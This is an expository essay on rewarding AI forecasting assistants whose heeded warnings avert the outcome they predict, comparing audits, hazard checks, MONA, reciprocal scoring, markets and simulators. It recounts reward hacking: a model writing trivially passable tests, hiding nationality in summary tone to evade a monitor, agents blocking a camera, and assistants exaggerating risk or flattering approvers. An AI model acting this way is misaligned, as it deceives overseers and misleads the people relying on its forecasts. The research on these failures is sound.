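*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies human experts who care about which decision is made. Without a suitable payment, these experts have an incentive to misreport so that they get the decision they want. The paper proposes a scoring rule that accounts for the expert's interest in the decision. With an AI system, the developer creates that interest by choosing the reward. If the developer knew exactly where the reward differed from the owner's welfare, correcting the reward would be simpler than designing such a rule.

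An accurate measure of the owner's result would remove the assistant's incentive to push her into a bad decision, but the assistant could still mislead her. Under a pure utility reward, a frightening exaggeration gets the same reward as an honest forecast if both lead to the best action, and a higher one if some owners would ignore the honest forecast. An owner who later discovers that the figures were inflated may stop listening, but this would reduce the reward only if the developer keeps training the assistant for long enough to include that loss.

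### Fining the assistant for false figures

An audit could in principle catch a dishonest forecast about the action nobody took. Chan is thinking of cases like a financial institution misreporting an important economic figure, where investigators can demand its documents.

If the developer adds a fine to an ordinary accuracy score, it has to be large to bring the report close to the truth. Take the storage firms whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and add a fine of c(r − 0.8)² to the expected Brier score for a report of r. The best report is then

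r = (2.35 + 1.6c) / (5 + 2c).

With no fine, this is 47%. It rises to 56% when c is 1, 73% when c is 10 and 79% when c is 100.

If the assistant receives flat pay instead of an accuracy score, even a small fine makes 80% the best report. Its pay then doesn't depend on whether the disks fail or the owner makes the repair, so it has no incentive to steer her. But this guarantee depends entirely on the auditor, and Chan notes that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one.

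Subtracting points from an AI system's reward would be easy, but nobody can look up the true risk for a firm that has already made the repair. An auditor could still check whether the disk readings that the assistant had when it wrote "80%" justified the figure.

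## Judging a warning by the evidence behind it

An auditor can judge a warning by the disk readings behind it, regardless of whether the disk failed that week. Several reward designs similarly score a warning by whether the disk really was failing, whether an expert approved the warning when the assistant sent it, whether other forecasters agree, or what happens in a simulation without the warning. None of them counts a warning as an error because the disk kept working after a repair. But each relies on a substitute for the unseen outcome without the warning, and that substitute can be wrong.

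### Checking the hazard instead of the harm

Many precautions protect people from a hazard without removing it. If a town evacuates, the weather service can still check whether the storm arrived. If the owner replaces a disk, a technician can test the old one. If the assistant reports a security flaw, the firm can fix the program and still try to exploit the flaw in an isolated copy of the old version.

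Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 87.5% chance that the disk is faulty. If 90% of faulty disks and 10% of sound ones fail within a week, the risk of failure is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80. The developer scores only the 87.5% estimate, by comparing it with the result of the technician's test. An honest report then has an expected Brier score of 0.109 whether or not the owner replaces the disk, because replacing it doesn't change whether it was faulty.

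The technician doesn't have to test every disk. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only some chance of a check. But the technician should choose the disks at random. If she tested only the disks that owners had replaced, an assistant with a sign-reversed Brier score could avoid every penalty by never warning anyone.

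Some real hazards don't need fixing. The assistant might report hundreds of genuine flaws in parts of programs that no intruder can reach. Every report would pass the test, and the firm would pay for unnecessary repairs. The developer can reduce this problem by making the test resemble the harm more closely. For example, the technician could run the old disk for the rest of the week under a load like the firm's usual one. This comes close to showing what would have happened without the repair, and no firm has to go without a warning. The result is less reliable if the test load differs from the firm's real one.

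Other precautions remove the hazard itself, so nobody can examine it afterward. When doctors treat a patient who is heading for septic shock, they can't observe what would have happened without treatment. A blood sample taken beforehand may confirm the infection, but many infected patients never go into shock, so the sample supports only part of the warning. Rewriting a damaged disk in place to repair it causes the same difficulty. The developer can save the evidence before anyone acts, but someone still has to judge how well it supports the warning.

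### Approving advice before the outcome

When the assistant sends its message, an engineer could look at the disk readings and rate how useful the warning is likely to be. She wouldn't yet know how the week ends, so the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found couldn't affect her rating.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents a training method that works this way. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one. The storage assistant would be doing this if it forecast a failure and then put extra load on the disks.

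Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on its own reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA trains each step only on

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The agent gains nothing now from a reward it might collect later, so any long-term planning that training teaches it has to come from the overseer. The overseer must give her approval without using what actually happened after the step.

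Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, turned a programming request into test cases and then wrote code to pass them. The reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

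In another environment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the new text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationalities had little effect on its performance.

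In the last environment, a simple grid called Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera and push in two blocks for double the reward, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's estimates. Larger errors made the intended behaviour less reliable, and the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, some planning horizons let it finish without cheating.

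*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast with the published code. It also replaced the exact approval with approval from a trained model. In that pilot, cheating did not return, but the agents learned too little of the task.

These are small, artificial tasks, and none involves a warning, but one result from the loan task is directly relevant to warnings. The researchers tried basing approval on what happened next. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and its score became the summary's approval. The hidden nationality reappeared in the summaries, even though each step was still trained on its own. An engineer who waited for the quiet week before approving the storage warning would bring back the original problem in much the same way.

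Farquhar and colleagues argue that approval given in advance will be safer than hindsight feedback for future systems that are much more capable than people. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and they give flattery as an example. A storage assistant could therefore earn approval with a convincing false alarm, and the engineer would have no later failure that could correct her impression.

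An overseer who can't judge a step can ask a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such a predictor may not share her aims. Traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and she would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

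Several forecasters can independently estimate what would have happened to a system without its repair. In reciprocal scoring, the organizer divides forecasters into separate groups and asks each person to predict the median forecast of another group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organizer can pay everyone before the week is over, so a repair doesn't affect the scores.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If a forecaster expects the others to research the question carefully, her best guess at their answer is her best guess at the truth. But if she expects everybody to answer zero to save effort, zero is the best answer for her too. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, this outcome disappears if everyone knows that at least one participant always does the research.

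They tested the scheme with 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group competed for prizes under Brier scoring and another under reciprocal scoring, while a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 under Brier scoring, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring on a second measure, which used each participant's full range of estimates.

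Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite a test of two groups predicting each other, because participants had to predict the answers of a panel of "superforecasters". These were people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and their own prizes depended on the real outcomes. Participants may reasonably have treated the panel's answers as the truth, but an ordinary group might not treat another ordinary group's answers that way.

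In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams did largely agree on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check those policy estimates, but the forecast without any new policy can be compared with the actual death toll. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths and the actual figure was about 379,000, so agreement between careful teams doesn't rule out a shared error.

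The wording of the question matters too. Karger and colleagues note that a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high. They therefore asked about a policy that starts immediately, with everything else unchanged. Owners who skip repairs tend to have quieter disks, so the storage developer should likewise ask what the risk would be if someone cancelled this repair today.

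Reciprocal scoring is weakest when only one forecaster has noticed the danger. Suppose one assistant has a microphone and can hear the disk grinding. It puts the risk at 95%, but it expects the others to say 10%, so it scores best by saying 10%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams help with facts anyone could look up, but less with readings from a sensor that only one assistant has.

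Forecasters can also coordinate. Lehmann describes an experiment with peer prediction, a related method that pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Participants played repeatedly and quickly settled on false reports that paid more, while people on flat pay were more truthful. Lying was unusually easy in that game. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models and reports that it resists deception without a stronger model as judge. Its theorems cover one participant deceiving alone, not several colluding. Copies of one model might not need to collude, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

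### Markets that settle themselves

A forecaster with private evidence has more reason to reveal it if the others can respond. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market on this principle:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and gives a new one.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
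3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast standing in for the truth.

If the final forecast is r, a forecaster who moves the figure from q₀ to q₁ earns

r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose the assistant with the microphone raises the forecast from 50% to 80%. It earns 0.19 if the market closes at 80%, but loses 0.22 if later forecasters don't believe it and the market closes at 50%.

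The flat fee ensures that several other people contribute information between any paid forecast and the final one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough of these people, each forecaster does best by being honest, as long as the others are too. If everybody repeats the same figure, nobody improves the forecast and the payments are zero, which makes copying unattractive.

The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational, start from the same prior beliefs and have separate pieces of evidence. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the last forecaster has enormous power. If the population is split between two sets of beliefs, a final forecaster from one side may ignore the reports from the other. If the last forecaster thought that grinding noises meant nothing, whoever gave the correct warning would take a loss.

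Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step. One real market paid its traders based on its final prices because the psychology replications they were betting on took too long. As Lehmann says, the traders thought they were in an ordinary market, so the market's 75% accuracy in predicting the results isn't evidence that the new design works. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding reports that nobody can verify, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

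*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market on evidence that outsiders can inspect instead of on the traders' beliefs. For the storage firm, the evidence might be a recording of the disk, and the developer would then go back to checking the hazard.

### Replaying the week without the warning

A simulator can estimate the missing outcome directly. The developer saves the state of the system just before the warning, runs the following week many times without it, and counts the failures. The warning then earns the expected saving from the repair, less its price. If the simulated risk without the repair is â and the repair costs c, the credit is

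100(â − b) − c.

Each percentage point of error in â changes the credit by 1. More runs reduce the random error, but they don't correct a simulator that is wrong about how disks wear out.

The credit is positive only if â is above b + c/100, which is the owner's action threshold t. A simulator can therefore be quite inaccurate and still reward the right behaviour, as long as its estimate is on the same side of the threshold as the true risk. For the failing disk, whose true risk is 80%, the estimate can be up to 50 points too low if the repair is cheap (t = 0.30), but only 10 points too low if it is expensive (t = 0.70). If a healthy disk has a 5% risk that the repair wouldn't reduce, a false alarm about the cheap repair earns credit once the estimate is more than 25 points too high.

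Rare disasters leave much less room for error in estimating the risk. The failure that would cost 100,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a repair costing 25 removes the risk, so the repair is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 4,000. A simulator that put the risk at 1 in 5,000 would penalize a warning that was well worth giving, and few developers would have the data to notice the mistake.

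Good average accuracy isn't enough either, because training favors outputs that exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator is right about 980 of 1,000 healthy disks but assigns the other 20, all from one old brand, a 90% risk. Each false alarm about that brand earns 100 × (0.90 − 0.05) − 25 = 60 for the cheap repair. An assistant trained on this reward could learn to warn every owner of the old brand.

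Farquhar and colleagues rank approval based on simulated outcomes among the less safe options. They say a perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives the assistant no reason to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. Liang and colleagues, who simulated customers choosing televisions, acknowledge that a simple simulated query may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A storage failure that spreads to the backups and then to customers' files would be such a chain.

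### When the evaluator lacks foresight

Developers reward outcomes partly because evaluators, like the misled shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues, often can't tell in advance which advice is good. The problem is worst for the most valuable warnings, because engineers won't approve a warning based on a pattern that none of them recognizes. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation of MONA. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught it. In 2025 they advised against training current systems with MONA and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

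Unlike the shoppers, who couldn't see the products' features, an engineer can see the disk readings. The developer can measure whether the readings give her enough foresight by checking the cases in which nobody acted. If she says that certain readings mean an 80% risk, about 40 of 50 such disks should fail when nobody repairs them. If only 25 fail, she is overestimating the danger. The developer can audit a panel of forecasters or a simulator in the same way.

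The audit does use outcomes, but to grade the evaluator on past cases rather than to reward the assistant for the latest one. It also requires withholding far fewer warnings than scoring only erased forecasts would. Fifty cases could be enough to check an engineer who then rates thousands of warnings, provided the later cases resemble the audited ones.

Her wrong rejections are easier to find than her wrong approvals. If she rejects a sound warning and the owner follows her advice, the disk will probably fail and reveal the mistake. If she approves a false alarm, the owner replaces the disk, so the absence of a failure that week doesn't show that the warning was false. The developer can therefore find missed dangers by auditing ordinary records, but finding false alarms requires withholding some approved warnings at random or testing the replaced disks.

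Even the easier half depends on the assistant still giving warnings that the engineer doubts. Training on her approval makes those warnings rarer, so the developer should run the audit early, before the assistant learns to tell her only what she already believes.

### The remedies compared

A remedy can stop penalizing heeded warnings without rewarding the harm they avert, so the table separates the two where they differ.

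| Remedy | What the developer scores | Data needed | Does it credit averted harm? | Does it reward false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Advice, after its consequences | Real or simulated consequences | Only if the rater also sees what happens without the warning | Yes, if the rater takes a quiet week as proof of success |
| Random withholding | Forecasts that nobody read | Outcomes for people who got no warning | Not directly, but it rewards stating the risk correctly | No |
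| Weighting cases where nobody acted | Forecasts in those cases | Records of everything that affected both the decision and the risk | Not directly, but it rewards stating the risk correctly | No, if the records are complete |
| Conditional forecasts with an accuracy score | The forecast for the action taken | The action and its outcome | No, but a heeded warning isn't an error | Yes, if the precaution makes the outcome more predictable |
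| Accuracy score without the bonus for predictable outcomes | The misreporting penalty alone | At least two similar cases for each action taken | No, but a heeded warning isn't an error | No, but it can leave them unpunished |
| Competing forecasters | Accuracy compared with rivals | Outcomes and several well-informed forecasters | No, but a heeded warning isn't an error | Not in theory |
| Utility reward, with or without a small reward for accuracy | The recipient's result | All costs and benefits, over many cases | Yes, on average | Yes, if the records miss some costs of the precaution |
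| Flat pay with fines | The reported risk against an auditor's estimate | An auditor who can estimate the risk | Not directly, but it rewards stating the risk correctly | Only if the auditor makes the same mistake |
| Hazard check | The claim that the hazard exists | A test that the precaution doesn't spoil | Yes, if the hazard would have caused harm | Not invented ones, but it rewards warnings about trivial hazards |
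| Approval before the outcome | Advice, given what was known | An overseer with enough foresight | Yes, if the overseer recognizes the danger | Yes, if they persuade the overseer |
| Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets | Agreement with other forecasters | Independent, well-informed forecasters | Yes, if the others recognize the danger | Yes, if the others share the mistake |
| Replay in a simulator | The simulated saving from the warning | A simulator that puts the risk on the right side of the threshold | Yes | Yes, where the simulator overstates the risk |
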